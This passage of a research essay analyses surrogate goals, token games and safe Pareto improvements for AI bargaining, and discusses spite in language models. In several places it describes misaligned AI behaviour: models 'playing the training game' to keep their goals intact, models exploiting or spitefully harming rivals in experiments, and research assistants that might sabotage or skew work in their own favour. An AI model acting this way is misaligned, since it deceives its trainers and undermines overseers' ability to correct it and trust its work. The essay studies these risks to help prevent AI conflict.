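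The defence also requires a conditional offer, but the offer in the published algorithm is unconditional. A counterpart could therefore renegotiate more aggressively and still receive the fallback. According to the agenda, the algorithm needs reworking for this reason. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but nobody has yet confirmed that the proof would still hold.

Finally, agents must be able to verify one another's counterfactual behaviour, meaning what each would have done in reply to a different program. Suppose B's program demands 80 per cent from agents that refuse to renegotiate and 95 per cent from those that agree. A would then be foolish to agree, but to discover this it has to know both the demand it receives and the one it would have received if it had chosen differently. If B's program is short and readable, A can find that out by reading it. If the program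 is a trained neural network, A could run a copy on many inputs, but it would learn only about those inputs, and B may not want to hand over a copy that A can search for weaknesses.

Controlling an agent's goals might make verification easier if others only need to check that the agent has a surrogate goal, a possibility the agenda raises. The auditing experiments suggest that even this check is difficult with current models. Still, a verified goal would cover many negotiations, including ones nobody had thought to test, whereas counterfactual demands depend on who is asking and what they offer. Renegotiation seems easier to verify than a surrogate goal when agents are built from readable code, but neither check is reliable yet for trained models, and it is unclear which will become practical first. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals*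 put the whole field at only about 2.5 full-time researchers in 2026.

### Token games

*Promises Made, Promises Kept*, by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, uses only commitments that others can check afterwards by watching what the parties do, so nobody has to inspect the agent. The reason it gives is that making a representative's altered goals credible requires a great deal of insight into how the representative decides, which seems unattainable when the decisions are made in the minds of people with a stake in the result.

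In its main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each chooses whether to claim all of it or only the disputed part, and whether to send its navy or make an announcement. Claiming everything is a dominated choice, so by default both claim only the disputed part. They are then left with a game of Chicken, in which they go to war if both send their navies.

Instead of playing this game directly, the countries can play a token game. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over at the same time. The words have an effect only because the countries have committed in advance to how they will act on each combination, sometimes using a public lottery to decide.

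| Papers | Payoffs if they had acted on them directly | What the countries do instead | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 20%: share the disputed part; 40% each: one country takes the whole seaway | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First "navy", second "announcement" | 5, 0 | First takes the whole seaway with probability 2/3, second with 1/3 | 5, 2 |
| First "announcement", second "navy" | 0, 5 | The reverse | 2, 5 |
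| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | Share the disputed part or fight, with equal probability | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the token game is isomorphic to the original and the countries should play it the same way. (The paper lists −5.5 in the last row, but its formula gives −4.) Neither country is worse off in any row.

The last row shows the disadvantage of leaving the players' goals unchanged. When both countries write "navy", they have to keep a 50 per cent chance of a real war, because players who keep their own values need a real loss to deter them. Without that risk, both would write "navy" more often. In the Demand Game, the parliaments could eliminate war entirely because they told their commissions to value a harmless clash as though it were a war.

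For the same reason, some disputes have no token game that helps. If a default outcome can't be improved for one player without hurting the other, its payoffs have to stay as they are. Each player's new payoffs must lie on a straight line when plotted against the old ones, so two such outcomes with different payoffs fix the whole line, and no payoffs can change. A token game can still help in the seaway dispute because a country values the whole seaway at more than the sum of its parts, which means that even a clear victory in the default game can be improved. In Clifton's extortion game, however, neither the outcome without a threat nor the one where the target gives in can be improved for one side without hurting the other. The theorem therefore implies that no token game can be an SPI there, although a surrogate goal can at least approximate one.

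Checking afterwards is easy because everyone can see where the ships are, but enforcement is hard. When the lottery gives the whole seaway to the first country, the second must make a full claim by announcement, which is worth −1 to it. If it claimed only the disputed part instead, it could trigger international outrage at its rival and get 10. To deter this, a court penalty or damage to its reputation would have to reduce its payoff by more than 11. Companies under contract may face penalties of that size, but states and powerful AIs often don't.

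Labels can also matter, since a language model might write "navy" on a piece of paper much more readily than it would send a real navy.

If every player can credibly reveal what it would have done by default, they can avoid these problems by agreeing to replace each bad outcome with a better one. An SPI then exists whenever some possible default outcome can be improved, even if the payoffs don't lie on a straight line. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* says that this is a strong requirement, and gives the example of a player whose default was to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. An AI developer might meet the requirement with a frozen model that anyone can consult, as long as the developer didn't make the model more aggressive in anticipation.

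### Commitment in place of goals

The table compares these methods with a surrogate goal.

| Method | Goal | Policy | Commitment | What others must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate goal | A new one of the right strength | Follows from the goal | Keep the goal and let the agent do the bargaining | That the agent has the goal |
| Matched responses | Unchanged | Give in equally often to both kinds of threat | Keep that rate where it was | Responses to both kinds of threat |
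| Simulated conflict | Unchanged | Bargain as if the conflict would be real | Honour the result | The simulator, then the loser's conduct |
| Renegotiation | Unchanged | Make the same demands whether or not the other side renegotiates | Act as the submitted program dictates | What the program would do against other programs |
| Token game | Unchanged | Play the token game like the original | Carry out the assigned actions | The actions, afterwards |

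A target can adopt a surrogate goal or a matching policy on its own, and then only needs threateners to notice. The remaining methods work only if the other side takes part, so they are less useful against an extortionist who has no interest in an agreement.

SPIs in general therefore do not require control of an agent's goals, but every method requires the agent to keep a commitment even when it would benefit from breaking it. Whether this amounts to alignment depends on how the commitment is enforced. If software holds the disputed money in escrow and releases it according to the token game, the agent's character is irrelevant, because the developer restricts what the agent can do and does not need to control its goals.

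Often no device will exist to enforce a commitment, so the agent itself must be disposed to keep it. Training that disposition into a model is an alignment problem, though a narrower one than intent alignment, because the commitment can be written down and a breach is usually easier to recognise than a subtly wrong goal. But the evidence on trained goals applies here too. A model that reliably keeps minor commitments in testing may still break one when keeping it would mean a major loss, such as defeat in a war.

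Intent alignment doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps its commitments, and can even lead it to break them. If the business owner's agent loses a simulated contest and he tells it to ignore the result, an agent that tries to do what he wants will try to get out of the commitment. A rival who foresees this won't accept the simulation. The agent has to be able to refuse its principal on this one point. Many developers would hesitate to build that ability into a system they otherwise want to be able to correct.

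## What remains of the proposal when the agent is misaligned

A surrogate goal is added to an agent's original goal, and the discussion so far has mostly assumed that the agent already cares about what its principal wants. An aligned agent may still have a faulty surrogate goal, such as one too weak to attract any threats. If the agent's original goal is wrong, the agent is misaligned however good its surrogate goal is.

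### Whom a surrogate goal protects

| Original goal | Surrogate goal | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Works | People, because executed threats hit something they don't value |
| Right | Faulty | Often nobody, because threateners still aim at what people value |
| Wrong | Works | The agent's own goal, and people only if attacks on that goal would have hurt them |
| Wrong | Faulty | Nobody reliably |

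In the second row, people are usually about as well off as they would be without a surrogate goal, unless the surrogate goal is too strong or damages the original one. In the third row, the surrogate goal protects what the agent cares about, so developers who add a perfect one to a misaligned agent mainly benefit the agent.

Suppose an AI runs a country's electricity grid. Its developers wanted it to keep people supplied with power, but it instead cares about how many power stations are running. A hostile state that wants something from this AI would threaten to bomb power stations. Bombing them would also cut off people's electricity, so a surrogate goal that deflected the threat would happen to protect people too. If the AI cared about storing as many digits of pi as possible, the obvious threat would be to erase its disks, and deflecting that threat would do nothing for anyone else.

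The most dangerous misaligned AI to be targeted by threats may be one whose goal resembles human values. If an AI wants as many people as possible to live under its care, whether or not they want to, threateners have a reason to harm people. A working surrogate goal would be very useful in that case.

Whether the threatener is aligned matters less. An aligned target with a surrogate goal can deflect threats made by an AI that doesn't care about people, as long as that AI prefers to lose less when it carries out a threat. The original proposal therefore suits a world with one aligned AI and several misaligned ones.

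### Where alignment is insufficient or unnecessary

In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a sequence of essays by Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni on when technical work to prevent AI conflict is worth doing separately from alignment. They consider conflict that the AIs' human principals would not have endorsed on reflection at the time of deployment. Separate work would be redundant if alignment were necessary and sufficient to prevent such conflict.

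They explain why alignment may be insufficient using a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show which failures must combine to cause an accident. Aligned AIs end up in a conflict their overseers would not endorse only if two things go wrong. First, an AI lacks some ability needed for cooperation, or it misunderstands what its overseers want in a conflict. It might misjudge how bad they would find a particular war, or how they would want to think through a hard bargaining problem. Second, the AI does not prevent the conflict by consulting its overseers.

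Conflict is less likely if it requires both failures, but a single event can cause both. A fast-moving crisis makes mistakes more likely and leaves no time to ask the overseers. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni also describe AIs that gradually and unintentionally corrupt their overseers' preferences, so that asking no longer helps, and catastrophes that leave the overseers unable to answer.

An aligned agent with a faulty surrogate goal falls under the first failure, since it lacks an ability it needs. Consulting the principal is an odd remedy here. If the business owner's agent asks him how to respond to a threat to burn $100, his honest answer is to refuse, because he would lose nothing if the money burned. An agent that always followed such answers would not be concession-equivalent, and his rival would go back to threatening to advertise. The owner therefore has to give his approval when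 he adopts the policy, before any threat is made.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think that making an AI less inclined to fight could prevent outcomes worse than extinction, even if developers fail to give it the right goals. They concede that it seems hard to steer how a misaligned AI behaves in a conflict, but they expect coarse changes to its preferences to survive misalignment better than detailed changes to how it bargains. Their main example of a coarse change is making an AI less spiteful.

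### What spite does to threats

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if it wants, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own satisfaction. This includes vengefulness and hatred of a particular group, but not punishing someone merely to deter others.

A spiteful threatener may not want the harmless substitute that a surrogate goal offers. In Clifton's toy game, if the threatener executes the default threat, it loses 2 and the principal loses 10. If it executes the surrogate threat, it loses 1.9 and the principal loses nothing. Suppose the threatener also gains 0.1 for each unit the principal loses. Its net loss from executing the default threat is then only 1, so it prefers that threat even if both are equally likely to succeed. Any spite above 0.01 per unit outweighs the 0.1 advantage that was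 supposed to make it switch.

The same spite makes threats more attractive in the first place. Counting its pleasure at the principal's losses, the threatener gains 5.5 from a concession instead of 5, and a default threat becomes worthwhile when the chance of a concession exceeds about 15 per cent, compared with 29 per cent without spite. If the threatener gains 0.2 per unit of the principal's loss, it loses nothing by carrying out the default threat, so it will prefer that threat to any surrogate threat that would leave it worse off if carried out.

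The effect of spite also depends on its target. If the threatener wants to frustrate the agent rather than its principal, a surrogate goal still works, because the agent minds both executed threats equally and the threatener loses less by carrying out the surrogate threat (0.9) than the default one (1). The principal is therefore safer when the threatener's spite is directed at the agent.

Clifton treats pure spite, where an agent's only aim is to minimise another's utility, as an unlikely extreme. Milder spite still shrinks the range of settlements that an agent prefers to conflict, as do a taste for risk and an unwillingness to forgive.

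### How competition could select for spite

The argument that developers could reduce spite without solving alignment begins with a hypothetical AI called SmartVault, which guards a vault and tells people what is inside. The usual worry is that training will teach it to give reports that people approve of, whether or not they are true. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni imagine training two SmartVaults in a shared environment, where the overseers repeatedly keep whichever system gets the higher reward.

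In an example with invented numbers, the first system scores 8 and the second 7 if both simply do their work. The second can interfere with the first system's reports, which lowers its own score by 1 point and the first's score by 3. The second then scores 6 and the first 5, so the overseers keep the second. They have selected a system that gave up part of its own score to reduce another's. If they had rewarded each system for its own score alone, interference would only have reduced the second system's reward by a point.

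More generally, if *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two systems' rewards, this kind of selection favours a first system that acts as if it were maximising *r*₁ − *c* · *r*₂ for some positive *c*. Each system may learn to care about something that went along with reward in training, such as approval, accurate reports or the absence of alarms, rather than reward itself. If this is *f*₁ for the first system and *f*₂ for the second, the competitive pressure favours maximising *f*₁ − *c* · *f*₂, whatever *f* turns out to be.

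Developers can predict whether a system will want to harm its counterpart without predicting its exact goal. They could fail to make either system truthful and still avoid making it want to harm its counterpart. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni compare this to human evolution. An observer might not have foreseen exactly what people would come to care about, but could have guessed from the structure of their interactions that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

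One of the argument's two conditions is that the AI must not yet be "playing the training game", which means behaving well in training because it understands the process and wants to get through it with its goals intact. Such an AI does whatever the reward favours, so changing the reward changes its behaviour in training but may leave its goals unchanged. The coarse change has to come earlier, while the goals are still forming.

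The other condition is that spite must generalise. A system that learned only to interfere with one rival's reports would cause trouble in only a few settings. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think general spite is more likely if an agent trains in several environments that reward harming others. It may be simpler to learn a single rule, to find out what the counterpart wants and prevent it, than to learn a separate target for each environment.

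Macé and colleagues suggest that spite could also come from sources other than competition. A spiteful reputation can make others give way, and AIs may copy spite from people or develop it by generalising badly from something else they learned. Their best example of bad generalisation involves agents that cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Nobody betrays anyone, so the punishment never happens in training, and nothing selects against making it far too harsh.

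Developers could reduce spite with simple measures, such as judging systems on absolute scores, replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering vengeful examples out of the training data. They would still want an AI to punish some uncooperative behaviour, so they need a test that separates spite from reasonable deterrence. Reducing spite could also backfire if other agents offer worse deals to an AI they consider mild. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because others may not know how spiteful the AI is. People also have less to lose when the AI that gets the worse deal is misaligned.

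### Coarse and fine-grained changes

A surrogate goal is a fine-grained change, because the agent has to treat surrogate threats exactly as it treats default ones and otherwise ignore the surrogate goal. Lowering spite only requires shifting the agent's preferences in the right direction.

| Change to the agent | What developers have to get right | If they only partly succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Less spite | The direction of the change | Somewhat less conflict |
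| Less appetite for risk | The direction and a rough amount | Fewer gambles on war, perhaps more concessions |
| Concession equivalence without a new goal | How often it gives in to each kind of threat | Possibly no benefit |
| Surrogate goal | The strength, scope and persistence of a new preference | Possibly no benefit, or more exposure to threats |

The right strength for a surrogate goal depends on how much the agent minds default threats, so developers who have misunderstood what a misaligned agent cares about also won't know how strong to make the goal. The electricity AI might refuse most threats against households but yield to nearly any threat against power stations. If its developers matched the surrogate goal to how it responds to threats against households, threateners would still target the power stations.

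Dhoot and colleagues' work on risk aversion is some evidence that the direction of a preference is easier to instil than its strength. But their models were not gaming their training, so the experiment can't show what survives in a model that games its training.

Whether even a coarse change lasts depends on how an AI's goals form. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. If early training matters a lot, an AI picks up a loose set of motives, some of these develop into a coherent goal, and the AI learns to game its training only after that. In this case, developers must be able to predict which motives a training method produces and whether spiteful motives lead to a spiteful final goal. If early training matters little, the final goal depends on what the reward favours and what kinds of solution neural networks tend to find. A less competitive reward could still help, provided networks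 don't naturally tend to deceive their trainers and the goal carries over to new situations as intended.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites findings that language models resist later training and drift back towards tendencies from pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn from huge amounts of text. If this holds generally, early changes last longer than late ones, which favours the coarse approach. It also suggests that vengeful stories in the pretraining text could matter more than a few competitive games later on. The same drift would tend to weaken a surrogate goal that developers later add by fine-tuning.

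### Spite in today's language models

Some recent experiments look for preferences of this kind. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight language models choose how to allocate points between themselves and another model. In one game the options, with the chooser's points first, were (5, 7), (4, 1), (2, −2) and (−1, −6). A model that picks the second option instead of the first gives up 1 point and leaves its counterpart with 6 fewer. The models could revise their choice after learning whether they were ahead, and again after seeing what the other model had supposedly chosen.

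Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that badly hurt its counterpart, even when it lost out too. A Qwen model began cooperatively but, after an aggressive move, sacrificed 4 points to lower the other player's score. Other models did not escalate in this way. Ramamoorthy and colleagues' labels for the models are questionable, however. They call Mistral-Small the most cooperative, yet in one game it reliably picked the same option as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose choices they interpret as seeking a relative advantage while using ethical language to disguise it. The prompts also presented the game as an evaluation and drew attention to who was leading, which a model may reasonably take as an instruction to win.

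Framing alone has a large effect. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four leading models of the time that their discussion was zero-sum and that the loser would be removed from the platform. A score for boasting, inflammatory language and personal attacks rose from 0.27 to 1.18 in persuasive writing, but only from 0.07 to 0.19 on questions with a definite answer. Adding a fair judge who commented on the quality of the work reduced the persuasive-writing score to 0.71. These results show rudeness under pressure, and no model had to give anything up to hurt another.

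Training experiments bear more directly on the argument about SmartVault. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, find that narrow fine-tuning can produce behaviour resembling human antisocial traits, so quite small changes can create dispositions of roughly this type. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small model that trained for its own reward against a fixed, much larger one. After about 50 training steps, it began to exploit the larger model with misleading proposals. The small model learned to cooperate when its opponent instead followed a policy resembling tit for tat, which responds to cooperation or betrayal in kind.

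The choice of opponents therefore changed the learner's behavior without anyone specifying a goal for it, which is encouraging for coarse methods. But the learner pursued its own reward throughout. Exploiting someone for gain differs from accepting a loss to harm them, and a surrogate goal can still deflect threats made by an exploiter.

Developers have found competition useful in training. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses zero-sum games between copies of a model to improve its reasoning, and *GameSmith* (2026) scales up the approach with artificially generated games. *Agon* (2026) rewards a model for outdoing a rival that has seen its work. In a zero-sum game, wanting to win and wanting the other side to lose lead to the same moves, so training rewards both motives equally. Macé and colleagues would like developers to replace this type of environment, but the improvement in reasoning gives developers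 a reason to keep it.

None of these experiments tests the central prediction. To test it, researchers would need to train two copies of one model, rewarding one for its own score and the other for its lead over a rival. They would then put both in new games where a player loses points by harming a stranger and gains no advantage. The case for coarse shaping would be much stronger if the second copy harmed strangers more often. If the two behaved alike, competitive training would look less worrying, at least at current scales.

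### Would capable AIs adopt these methods themselves?

Developers could arguably leave surrogate goals to the AI. An SPI benefits each party by that party's own standards, so an AI has a reason to use one whatever its goals are. A sufficiently capable AI would also know its own goal better than its developers did, and could choose a surrogate goal of the right strength. Miller and colleagues, who expect that an advanced AI might rewrite its own utility function, note that others would need to observe at least part of that function. Such an AI would therefore have its own reasons to work on how to prove its goals to others.

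On this view, developers only need to avoid closing off the option. They wouldn't have to specify, instil or maintain anything, and the method could help even in conflicts between AIs that nobody managed to align.

The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts much of this, but considers the use of SPIs likely but not certain, since a hasty commitment or a ban on value change could still rule them out. It also doubts that general progress in AI will automatically bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, since a system can be excellent at mathematics and still commit too soon. It thinks that even a modest increase in the chance of an SPI is worth some effort because the conflicts could be enormous.

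Timing is another weakness, because AIs might not understand SPIs well until after the first serious conflict. Clifton points out that an AI might know how to build a more transparent successor but put it off, because the work takes time and a rival could get ahead in the meantime. The Center gives timing less emphasis in its agenda, reasoning that asking developers to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to use it early.

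Keeping it open also has a drawback, because an instruction to avoid hasty commitments could make an AI put off commitments that would have supported an SPI. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants to target clear reasoning errors and leave the general bargaining style alone. One of its simplest suggestions is to include good explanations of SPIs in training data. This measure is also coarse, but it supplies knowledge instead of a preference, and a misaligned AI can still use that knowledge.

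The argument from self-interest also doesn't apply to an AI that conflict wouldn't make worse off, because such an AI gains nothing from a harmless substitute. Strong spite would therefore remove the incentive the argument relies on. This is the best reason to combine coarse shaping with SPIs. Coarse shaping may not give a misaligned AI good goals, but it could leave the AI with goals that make a bargain possible.

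An SPI is safe for its parties, which may not include people. Suppose two misaligned AIs that were about to fight over a continent agree to simulate the war instead. The inhabitants escape the bombardment, which could be a very large benefit, but then face a winner whose forces are undamaged. Similarly, a misaligned AI choosing its own surrogate goal would pick an event that is harmless by its own standards, and would have no reason to check whether the event would harm people.

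### What to work on first

Developers would almost have to solve alignment before instilling a surrogate goal. They would need much the same skills to instil it as to instil the agent's original goal, and if the original goal is wrong, people would benefit only by luck. A researcher who expected alignment to fail would do better to work on reducing spite, or on keeping safe Pareto improvements available to whatever AIs emerge. In a middle case, the agent's goal is close to human values and the surrogate goal is good enough, but nobody knows how likely that is.

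Work on alignment and work on surrogate goals also support each other. Threateners can pressure an aligned AI by harming people, so progress in alignment creates some of the danger that surrogate goals are meant to remove. It creates the most danger when the aligned AI shares the world with misaligned ones.

A third position is to align AI systems first and have them do the remaining research on conflict. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni take this seriously. They advise putting off questions that can wait, since aligned assistants might work far faster than people, and thinking now about how to use such assistants well. One product they have in mind is a manual for overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to prevent. They also warn that AI systems might become irreversibly misaligned before they are good enough to help, and acknowledge that alignment research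 might still be the better way to reduce conflict.

The deferral argument works well for much of the theory in the earlier sections, such as how to choose among several SPIs or how to specify a surrogate goal for an unfamiliar environment. An assistant that solved these problems in a month would make years of present work unnecessary. The argument is weak for work with a deadline, because a later assistant could not undo a binding commitment, remove spite from an AI that already games its training, or record how often a model gave in to threats before surrogate goals began to influence its design.

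Delegating research to AI assistants also needs preparation. The Center on Long-Term Risk is building a benchmark to learn which research tasks assistants can do alone and where they should check with a person. The tasks include finding where a document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs" and reproducing unpublished results. Conceptual arguments are hard to grade, and an assistant may have mistaken attitudes to decision theory that nothing in its experience corrects. Those attitudes could shape whether later AIs see any reason to use an SPI.

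The Center worries less about sabotage, because an SPI benefits all parties and so gives a misaligned assistant no clear motive to spoil research on it. This is plausible when the choice is whether to use SPIs at all. It is less reassuring when several SPIs are available and divide the gains differently, because an assistant that expected to be one of the parties could favour the one that gave it the most.
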